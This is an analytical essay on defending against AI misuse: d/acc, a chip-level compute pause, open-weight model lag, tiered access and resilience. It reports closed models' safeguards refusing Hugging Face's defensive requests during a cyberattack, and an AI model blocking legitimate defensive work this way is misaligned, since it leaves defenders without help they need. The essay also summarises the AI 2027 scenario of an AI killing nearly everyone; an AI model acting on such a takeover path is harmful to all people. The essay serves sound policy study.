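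The second area is biological. Buterin wants cleaner indoor air, cheap tests, early detection through wastewater, and open-source vaccines that any region could make within a month of an outbreak. He describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042 that fades because air filters have already slowed it and 60 per cent of people voluntarily wear masks or stay at home when prompted by a pocket tester. If those people stopped transmitting the virus altogether and the rest changed nothing, the outbreak would shrink only if each case had been infecting fewer than 2.5 others on average. Against a very contagious virus, the filters would have to provide most of the reduction in transmission.

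He separates the last two areas, cyber defence and information defence, by whether reasonable people can agree who the attacker is. Cyber defence deals with cases where they usually can, such as a break-in to a bank account, and includes secure chips, hardened operating systems and the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier. Information defence deals with complaints such as misinformation, where people often disagree about who the attacker is. Here he likes Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on the social network X when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction. This helps readers identify many falsehoods without an official deciding what is true.

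### Liability and a pause button

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They argued that if AI far more capable than humans is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defences, and somebody has to slow the dangerous work as well. Buterin proposed two measures in response in his 2025 essay.

The first is legal liability. Users decide what an AI system does, so he would hold them responsible first. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider the companies that offer or build the system. He adds a less familiar target, the owner of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a disaster. This would give a laboratory a reason to secure machines that an intruder could use to make a pathogen. The incentive is limited, because a laboratory worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, whether the damage comes to $100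 million or $100 billion. Liability also depends on working courts, which may not survive a disaster large enough to ruin a civilisation.

If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. In one version, every industrial-scale AI chip would stop working unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. The scheme would not cover laptops and phones.

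Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. The pause would also hinder defenders who use large computers to design vaccines or find flaws in software. It fits poorly with his distrust of central authority, because each chip would need all three signatures and any one of the bodies could halt the world's large-scale AI by withholding its own. In the interview with Wiblin, he had warned that once a means of stopping technology exists, many people will try to seize it for ends they already had. His all-or-nothing design guards against favouritism, but it would make control of the pause more valuable to anyone who wanted to blackmail the world.

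### The argument over AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In one, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. The weapons would be much the same in a case of misuse, though here the AI acts on its own. Buterin replied in July with his most detailed defence of the programme since the two essays. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

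Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker enormous new powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argues that a world that has cured cancer by 2029, as this one has, should also be able to install air filters. He guesses that better air could cut the spread of a virus fourfold, warning infected people promptly could cut it threefold, and a general boost to immunity could cut it 1.5-fold, for a combined eighteenfold reduction. A later section examines whether real measures perform this well. He concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), although he thinks defences against them are easier to imagine.

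Buterin concludes that defence should "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is preferable where there is a choice, but says there often isn't one. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. That seems right, and it means d/acc is not a complete answer, because somebody still has to look for the attackers where protecting every possible victim isn't feasible.

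Kokotajlo also fears that defenders would lose if their AI were six months behind the attacker's. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that installing physical defences takes years, so six months should matter little. With human misuse, defenders will often have the lead, because governments and large companies tend to have powerful tools before a lone attacker does.

Buterin has moved somewhat closer to his critics on the speed of AI development. In the reply, he says that superintelligent AI would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty, and he favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware with no exemption for armies. According to Big Think, he complained in August 2025 that developers were making AI as independent of people as possible when more human control would improve both results and safety. His political condition from 2023 has not changed.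 *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

### Who pays for shared protection

Suppose, using invented figures, that better ventilation would cost a café owner $2,000 a year, save her $500 in staff sickness, and save her customers and the people they would have infected $10,000. Society would gain $8,500 a year, but she would lose $1,500, so she doesn't buy it. Protection against an attack that may never come is even harder to sell. And if the designers of a vaccine give the recipe away so that every region can make it, as supporters of d/acc would like, they give up the usual way of recovering their costs.

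Some defences attract private money. Companies pay to protect their own networks, and 80,000 Hours reported in 2024 that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a programme for founders building defensive technology. But funding for shared defences has depended to a surprising degree on luck. Balvi, a fund that has supported air cleaning, rapid tests and open-source vaccines, began with what Buterin describes as an accidental windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021.

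Buterin has spent years on ways to pay for such goods without a central planner. Under *quadratic funding*, a sponsor tops up private donations so that each project's total is proportional to the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

total ∝ (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The formula gives $10,000 if a hundred people contribute a dollar each, but only $100 if one person contributes a hundred dollars. The money therefore goes where many people benefit a little, which suits goods like clean air. Buterin reports that critics found it easily became a popularity contest in practice, and that obscure software on which everything else depended got nothing. The formula also doesn't distinguish defence from attack. Buterin remarks in the earlier essay that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war.

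His newer scheme, *deep funding*, asks jurors smaller questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Anyone may submit an AI model to answer the remaining questions, and the scheme gives weight to the models whose answers best match the jurors'. He has good reason to avoid large questions. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. Jurors can judge a software library by what other programmers have built on it, but nobody has comparable evidence about which defence would matter most in an attack that has never happened.

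Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, doubts that societies will build defences early at all. Commenting on Kokotajlo's repost, he noted that even after Covid-19 there had been no massive investment in fast, pre-emptive defences. Buterin had made almost the same complaint a year earlier in the interview with Wiblin. He said that vaccine programmes had stalled and hardly anyone was installing the air filters that experts recommend, although such measures required no authoritarianism and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most. Buterin concludes that a large gain is available cheaply, while Yudkowsky takes the inaction as evidence of how people behave. Anyone whose plan relies on defences arriving first has to explain why people will behave differently next time.

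### The OpenAI Foundation and the history of fire

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the AI company OpenAI, is a new source of money for defences. *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba, 2026) sets out its programme, which covers engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In biology, the foundation gives priority to *pathogen-agnostic* defences, which work against many pathogens, so nobody has to know in advance which one will spread. In computer security, it plans to help organisations that can't afford to protect themselves.

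Zaremba writes that the foundation is "working to finalize" more than $130 million in grants, which is under 3 per cent of Buterin's $5 billion. He names no recipients and does not divide the sum among the four areas, so the figure shows what the foundation intends to give but little about what anyone has received. The foundation also expects to invest $25 billion "in the years ahead", but that total includes research on curing diseases.

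The case for the programme rests on comparing AI with fire and electricity. Fire burned whole cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. Workers and bystanders were electrocuted before there were insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories and a National Electrical Code. Zaremba expects AI to need similar protections, built within years instead of decades or millennia.

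The foundation has a financial interest in telling the story this way. It owns a large share of OpenAI, so it gains when the company sells more of the technology that society is supposed to become resilient against, and grants for resilience don't restrict those sales. In the history he tells, however, hydrants protect everyone at public expense, while electrical codes bind the people who make and install the equipment, who must pay to comply. The comparison is at least as good an argument for binding rules on AI companies as for philanthropy.

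Safety codes are better suited to preventing accidents than misuse. An electrician who follows the code has dealt with most of the dangers of electric current, because the way electricity behaves doesn't change. But a person who wants to cause harm can read the code and look for what it leaves out.

### Tools that serve both sides

Many technologies can't be cleanly divided into attack and defence. Big Think gives the example of RFdiffusion, an AI tool for designing proteins that can speed up work on vaccines but could also speed up work on pathogens. Buterin is similarly wary of military technology, because someone who joins the field to help one country defend itself can't know who will use the result five years later. Buterin accepts that the line is blurred but thinks the principle of building defences first still holds, much as people still value freedom while arguing about what it covers.

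We can sort the blurred cases by how much an attacker would gain from having the defence. He would gain very little from an air filter or a field of potatoes. A fast vaccine platform might help him somewhat, since he could immunise his own followers before releasing a virus. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, and a later section discusses who that is likely to be. The case for building defences first is strongest for those that would help an attacker least.

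Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, raised a deeper objection when he asked Big Think, "Defensive of who, from what?" The article adds that anybody can present surveillance, censorship or monopoly as defence. This is a serious problem for information defence, where people disagree about who is attacking. It matters less for defence against a plague meant to kill millions, which nearly everyone would want to stop.

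Decentralisation raises a similar difficulty. A large group can build whatever a small group can, and usually more of it, so technology that strengthens small groups may strengthen large ones more. Even the tools that d/acc favours often come from large producers. A household can run its own solar panel but can't make one, and a single company owns Starlink. Supporters of d/acc have to reply that small groups can defend themselves without matching large ones. The Swiss never had to be stronger than their neighbours, only hard enough to conquer that invasion wasn't worthwhile. The objection has little force when the attacker acts alone, because the defenders are then the larger group.

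### When there is no defence

There may be no adequate protection against some attacks, however much the victim spends. Destroying things is generally easier than keeping them in order, and much of what people call defence in nuclear strategy is the threat of retaliation. Buterin suggests in his reply to *AI 2027* that a defence may deter an attacker merely by making failure likely. That could deter an AI or a government with a good position to lose, but it won't deter the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation even if it ruined them too.

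Even a good defence may not last. The introduction to the interview with Wiblin describes how the Mohists in ancient China helped cities build better walls, which reduced the toll of invasion until siege technology improved enough to overcome them. A society that builds defences first therefore commits itself to building them again, and to paying for their upkeep through long periods without attacks. When an attack can't be stopped, defences can only limit the damage, as in Buterin's example of local food supplies after a nuclear war.

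### A map of inventions that nobody has made

Putting inventions in a safer order requires knowing which ones are dangerous before they exist. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that people should identify the black balls in advance and leave them undeveloped, even though Bostrom's urn makes such foresight look hopeless. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, showing which inventions depend on which others. Analysts could then mark the branches that lead to danger and those that might help stabilise the world.

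Part of the map would come from *exploratory engineering*, the study of techniques that known physics permits but nobody can build yet. For the rest, Ćirković points to methods that companies already use to choose between technologies, such as surveys of experts, patent analysis and computer simulation. Researchers have applied one family of these methods to the aerospace industry. It scores each option on several criteria that may conflict, allows vague scores, and combines them into a ranking. Choosing among projects that engineers can already describe is much easier than finding a weapon that nobody has thought of.

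Ćirković expects the objection that the whole space of technology is too complex to map. He answers that a car has tens of thousands of parts, yet a good mechanic can repair it with a rough mental picture of what each group of parts does. He also recalls experts who wrongly declared things impossible. Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concludes that the burden of proof lies on the sceptic.

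The examples also support the opposite view. If the man who flew the first aeroplane could not foresee what aeroplanes would do, a panel of experts may not do much better with weapons. The mechanic's picture of the car is reliable because other people designed it and have repaired thousands like it. A map drawn in 1933 might have included Szilard's chain reaction, but not how hard a bomb would be to make. An accurate map would also guide attackers, so its makers would have to keep the most important parts secret and would face the same difficulties that Szilard would have faced.

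A rough map could still be useful, and how accurate it must be depends on the decision. Anyone who wants to slow down a line of research needs to be fairly sure where it leads, because a wrong guess either blocks a useful invention or lets a dangerous one through. Choosing which defences to build takes less foresight when one defence covers many threats. Clean indoor air, for example, would hinder an airborne virus that wasn't on the map.

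## The case for limiting access to gain time

Air filters and secure software take time to develop and install. A society can gain some of that time by letting only a few people use a dangerous technology at first and admitting others as the defences arrive. In the worked example from the first section, 100 million people had access and 0.1 attacks succeeded each year. If access were limited to 100,000 people typical of that group, the rate would fall a thousandfold, about as much as if some other factor were halved ten times, and nobody would have to watch the remaining 99.9 million. The actual reduction could be larger or smaller. Vetting should keep out some of those inclined to attack, but people who pass it would probably be more skilled than average, so more of their attempts might succeed.

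Holding back too much is also easier to correct than releasing too much, because a developer can release a withheld tool later but can't recall the copies of a published one. The delay may do harm if the tool would have saved lives, but even someone who thinks a new tool is probably harmless could reasonably want to wait while others test it.

Most recent work on this strategy concerns AI models, which are expensive to create but cheap to copy.

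### Why a few developers usually get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why only a few companies are likely to have a dangerous AI capability at first, and why others will follow. Developers train a model by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips. Chips become cheaper and better algorithms need fewer calculations, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as

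p = f_a(f_h(i))

Spending i dollars buys f_h(i) calculations, which the algorithm, f_a, turns into performance, p. Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more people can afford it. This is the *access effect*. A given amount of spending also buys better performance each year, which is the *performance effect*.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the number of calculations a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the number needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halves every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of a given capability about every six and a half months. A capability that cost $100 million to create would cost about $8 million after two years, $620,000 after four and less than $4,000 after eight. The cost of training an image classifier to a standard level of accuracy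 fell about 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, which is fairly close to the 160-fold fall these rates would produce. Costs may fall at a different rate for other kinds of model.

The performance effect keeps the leaders ahead in the meantime, because a company that keeps spending $100 million gets a better model every year, and the largest companies have been spending more each year. They will usually be the first to reach a new capability, whether useful or dangerous. Pilz and colleagues call the time before malicious people get the same capability a "critical period" for preparing society.

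Limiting access does not always gain useful time. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending brought almost no improvement and others could catch up. If a dangerous capability has such a ceiling, the leaders' only remaining advantage may be that they can run more copies of the model. Some dangerous tools may also need little computing from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, a language model that came out in the same year. And if a developer doesn't notice everything its model can do, the critical period can pass without anybody preparing.

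### Lasting barriers or a head start

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists altogether. Governments would treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies each chip and its recipient, inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records, and a chip could shut down if it was in the wrong country. Companies would guard their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, against theft and against leaks by employees who believe that everyone should have them. Companies would also check users' identities, so that a virologist with a legitimate purpose could get help that an anonymous newcomer could not.

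Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They think rival states could agree to limit access because terrorism threatens all of them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an American programme helped secure its uranium and chemical weapons, and this benefited both countries.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), replies that this wrongly assumes a dangerous capability will stay equally hard to obtain. Controlling the most advanced models of the day may be feasible, because they need enormous computing clusters. But preventing misuse means controlling a particular capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, and that capability costs less to develop every year. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and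 less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Lasting control takes a lot of effort and money, even when the bottleneck is physical. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* points out that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation.

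Toner's alternative is the *adaptation buffer*, the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. She takes it as certain that the capability will spread, and wants to use the delay to prepare. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and help the operators of power and water systems rework their security. They could gain more time by forecasting the capability earlier and by delaying open release for months or years. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens.

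The two sides would do many of the same things for the first year or two. They disagree about what should happen if the buffer runs out before there is an adequate defence. Toner admits that her strategy might then fail to prevent a catastrophe, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. Pilz and colleagues think governments should prepare ways to restrict capabilities that heavily favour attackers. Even imperfect restrictions of this kind could be very valuable. But as costs fell, enforcing them would mean monitoring more and more people, until the system resembled the surveillance that Bostrom describes.

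### How long the head start is now

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, while people can use a closed model only through its developer. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models is a rough measure of the buffer.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had lagged the leading model by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. Both figures come from an index that combines many tests of general ability.

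The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The simulation had no active defenders, so it does not show how either model would fare against a well-guarded company.

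*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the newest measurements of how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
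| AISI | Cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Earlier leading scores | 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

The lag on cyber tasks has shrunk, while the average lag measured by Epoch AI has grown slightly. The true gap may be wider than most of these figures. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of that difference may be due to outside companies running the open-weight models badly. Leading developers also keep some of their best models to themselves.

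The average time open models take to catch up with the leading closed ones can mislead about a particular danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But AISI and its American counterpart found that its predecessor, Kimi K3, was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, despite being the best open-weight model for them, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Open models may therefore take longer to catch up in hacking than in office work. They could also catch up suddenly. Toner warns that a new technique might make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

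### What fits into a few months

A programmer can often repair a known flaw in software within days, and a well-run company may install the repair soon afterwards. A waterworks may need months, because it has to test the change on equipment it can't easily switch off. Replacing that equipment, or fitting better ventilation in a country's schools and offices, would take years. These are only orders of magnitude, but they show that a four-month buffer is enough for some defences and makes almost no difference to others.

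Suppose that refitting buildings takes five years and protects nobody until it is finished. Suppose also that work starts when a dangerous capability first appears, and that once the capability is widely available, attacks succeed at the earlier rate of 0.1 a year. With no buffer, the chance of at least one successful attack before the work is finished is 39 per cent. A four-month buffer reduces it to 37 per cent, and a two-year buffer to 26 per cent. If the work began three years earlier because forecasters saw the capability coming, even a four-month buffer would reduce the chance to 15 per cent.

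Early warning therefore helps slow defences more than any delay that developers are likely to achieve. Partly finished work would also help some people, and a ventilation system installed because of one pathogen will still be there for the next. A government that waited for each new capability before starting would lose that advantage. Delay matters more for software, provided that its maintainers can use the new model during the delay.

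### Tiered access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied this idea to hacking when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as the company's first at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber functions. OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

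OpenAI can run such tiers because it keeps the weights. Even the most trusted testers only send requests to the company's computers, so OpenAI can watch for misuse and close accounts. If open-weight models took four to seven months to match Astra on cyber tasks, they would do so between early January and early April 2027. AISI warns against projecting its figures forward, because the open-weight models it tested had caught up only with closed models from before the large jumps in cyber capability in April 2026.

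The organisations that most need protection may not be among the testers. A small hospital, for example, is unlikely to have anyone who could use Astra's full functions. It would benefit mainly if a tester found and repaired a flaw in software the hospital also runs.

### The dispute over open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and others can remove the model's safeguards. A licence that forbids misuse offers little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. Capabilities also get cheaper to use as they spread. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Opus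 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier.

Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone, and no company can change or withdraw it. Independent researchers can examine how the model works, and some of AISI's own safety research requires access to weights. Pilz and colleagues would give the weights of the most advanced models only to responsible researchers. This would preserve some of the scrutiny, but if developers chose the researchers, they might leave out their harshest critics.

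Defenders sometimes need open-weight models urgently. When Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, suffered a cyberattack, it asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used an open-weight model from the GLM family, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. This is a single case, and a better system for verifying defenders might have prevented the problem, but it would have to approve them quickly, because somebody in the middle of an attack can't wait a week.

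The argument about power is harder to settle. If only a few companies and governments have advanced AI, everybody else depends on their goodwill, and Buterin's worries about central authority apply. Open-weight models reduce that dependence, but they do less to equalise power, because the leaders still have better models and can run far more copies of them. A model six months behind may be enough to free a business from its supplier and still be no match for a government that has the newest one.

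The dispute became a political fight in July 2026. Less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but Google and OpenAI joined a day later. Such a ban would do little against misuse, because a terrorist could still download the models after law-abiding companies stopped using them.

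Özcan and colleagues propose deciding case by case, with developers publishing weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Much then depends on what a model adds to those already available. Withholding a model gains no time if it can do no more harm than those people can already download, but publishing the first model to cross a dangerous threshold ends the buffer at once. Delaying that model by six months would postpone its benefits by six months, whereas releasing it too early could not be undone. This favours waiting when there are specific defences to build in the meantime, but the argument is weaker when nobody plans to build them.

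### Rediscovery and leaks

One developer's restraint gains little time if others are close behind. Suppose each developer working on a capability takes 24 months on average to reach and publish it, with random and independent timing. With four developers, the first publication comes after six months on average, and with twelve, after two. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues conclude in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous to release.

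Developers are not fully independent, however. Some train their models on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*, and the White House has accused Chinese companies of doing this illicitly. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness on cyber tasks. If the stronger models refused to answer questions about hacking, Kimi K3 would have had little to copy. In that case, restricting the leading model's most dangerous functions would also slow the developers that copy it, and the buffer would be longer than one would expect from the number of rivals.

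Secrecy can also fail through theft. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible to protect model weights against the most capable states, because the attempt would take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies rely on. They aim instead to stop theft by terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. A rival government that steals a model has reasons not to share it with terrorists, so such a theft may add less to the risk of misuse than publication would. Still, the weights could leak from each additional holder, and anyone who gets them can copy them indefinitely.

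### Who counts as trusted

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest keeping safeguards on new anonymous accounts and removing them for corporate customers. This is easy to administer, but it favours large, established organisations. A volunteer who maintains software that millions of people use may look less trustworthy than a bank, and a researcher in a poor country may have no institution to vouch for her. The developer also has a commercial interest in pleasing its largest customers, and a government that influences who gets access could favour its allies or its own hackers.

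Publishing clear criteria, offering a quick appeal to someone outside the company, and approving likely defenders before an emergency would reduce these problems. Approving more people adds risk, since an attacker may steal a trusted user's account or pass the checks himself. But a developer can close an account, while it can't retrieve weights it has published. Developers can therefore be more generous with supervised access than with the weights.

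The restrictions should also expire. Once an open-weight model can do the same things without refusing, attackers can download that model instead. A closed model's refusals then no longer keep the capability from attackers, but they may still block a defender like Hugging Face.

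## The case that ordinary institutions can adapt and recover

Restricting access and building specific defences usually depend on knowing what is dangerous before it does much harm. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people seldom know this. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted two strategies. *Anticipation* means spending resources to prevent predicted harms. *Resilience*, in his sense, means keeping resources general so that people can cope with harms nobody predicted and learn from them.

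Wildavsky (1979) had already defended this preference in *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote a few days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor. He objected to the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that possible harms are endless compared with those that have occurred, so guarding against all of them is very expensive. Small organisations can't bear the cost, and large ones take over. When a surprise comes, the response is uniform and probably wrong and late, and the money that could have paid for a better one has been spent. But he did not want to leave everything to resilience, because that would overwhelm people's ability to respond. He would guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they occurred.

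### When each strategy is better

For anticipation to work, people have to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs general resources, which an article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky on Econlib, an economics website, lists as organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. Where they can do only one of these, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation.

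A simple calculation shows why he required both. Suppose a city can spend its safety budget either on a defence against one predicted attack or on general emergency services, and that all attacks would do equal damage. Let q be the chance that the next attack is the predicted one, s the share of its damage that the specific defence would prevent, and r the share that emergency services would prevent in any attack. The specific defence is better only if

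q × s > r

If emergency services would prevent half the damage, r is 0.5 and the choice is as follows.

| Chance that the prediction is right (q) | Share of damage the defence prevents (s) | q × s | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Specific defence |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | Emergency services |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | Emergency services |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | Emergency services |

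Deliberate misuse tends to lower q, because an attacker who sees the defence can choose another target, and a lower q favours resilience. But the rule also depends on r, and emergency services might prevent almost none of the deaths from a pathogen that could kill billions. If r is 0.02, the specific defence is better in every row. Wildavsky's preference for resilience is therefore weakest for the disasters that most concern Bostrom.

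Short objects that some damage may have a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, and that a society that learns by trial and error may discover the threshold only by crossing it. Wildavsky wanted societies to expose themselves to the unknown in small doses to maintain their ability to cope, but with misuse the attacker chooses the dose. Short also thinks Wildavsky gave trial and error too much credit for the long improvement in public health, some of which came from governments that monitored disease and acted early.

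On biotechnology, however, Short largely agreed with him. Short thought its problems were too hard to foresee and its advances too hard to stop, so policy could do little except demand responsible behaviour from practitioners and cope with dangers as they arose. A malicious practitioner will ignore that demand, so under this policy society can only cope with misuse once it happens.

### AI as normal technology

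The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar preference to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new tool. They make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. In their view, drastic measures meant to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

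Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse downstream of the AI model, with firms such as email providers and banks, because those firms can see more signs of misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so the company that runs the model has little information to tell them apart. An email provider can see that one sender has written to ten thousand strangers, and a bank can see that a customer who never sends money abroad is about to do so.

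In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute calls non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. According to the commentator Stephen Downes, Kapoor also objects that extraordinary restrictions limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, bypass the normal processes of government, and tend to respond to harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. Downes reports that the main objection to resilience is that it requires many more people and organisations to act. For example, a government can license a handful of chip makers, but it can't secure every hospital by persuading one company.

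Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that this work will happen on its own. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan answered a question about society's readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." The later essay is more cautious and warns that policymakers who fail to invest heavily in resilience may be forced into restrictions that are more onerous and less effective.

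Slow diffusion is weak support for this position because it applies mainly to law-abiding organisations. A hospital has to test a new AI system, buy it and train its staff, while a thief can try one the day it appears and needs only a few successes. If AI spreads slowly through hospitals and waterworks, so will any defence that uses it. The later essay treats resilience to misuse as a separate argument from the slow effect on jobs. The case for downstream defences could therefore survive even if AI spreads quickly, but only if institutions act faster than they usually do.

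### The adaptation cycle, applied to fraud

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability while the number of people with access to it stays fixed. They sort measures into three kinds: those that *avoid* a harmful use by making it less frequent, those that *defend* against it by making it fail, and those that *remedy* the harm afterwards. These measures are part of a cycle that begins with identifying a risk and that society repeats as the technology and its users change.

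Their own examples are election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but fraud is easier to follow. Suppose that thieves copy young people's voices from online videos and telephone their grandparents to ask for money. They make 100,000 calls, 1 per cent of which succeed, and each victim loses $5,000. The total loss is $5 million. (All these numbers are invented.)

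Banks first have to notice the pattern, which is easier if they pool their complaints. Companies that sell voice-copying software could help avoid some of the calls by requiring proof that the speaker consents. Suppose this cuts calls by only 30 per cent, because some thieves will use software that anyone can download. Banks could defend against the rest by holding any large first payment to a new account for a day, and families could agree on a password. If this stops 60 per cent of the remaining thefts, the loss falls to $1.4 million. Banks could then remedy some of the harm by freezing the accounts that received the money. If they recover half of it, victims lose $700,000, or 14 per cent of the original sum, even though no single measure removes more than 60 per cent of the loss remaining at that step.

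The thieves will then look for a way round the delay. They might ask for several payments too small to trigger it, and the banks would have to start again. How well customers are protected depends on how quickly banks respond compared with how often thieves change their methods. If thieves adopt a new method every twelve months and banks take nine months to stop each one, customers are exposed three-quarters of the time. If banks need only three months, that falls to a quarter. But if thieves change their method every six months, banks that need nine are always working on an old one. Since downloadable AI models trail the best by only a few months, new methods could plausibly arrive that often.

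Laws can speed up the response. If banks had to refund victims, for example, they would bear the cost of responding slowly, and they are best placed to respond faster.

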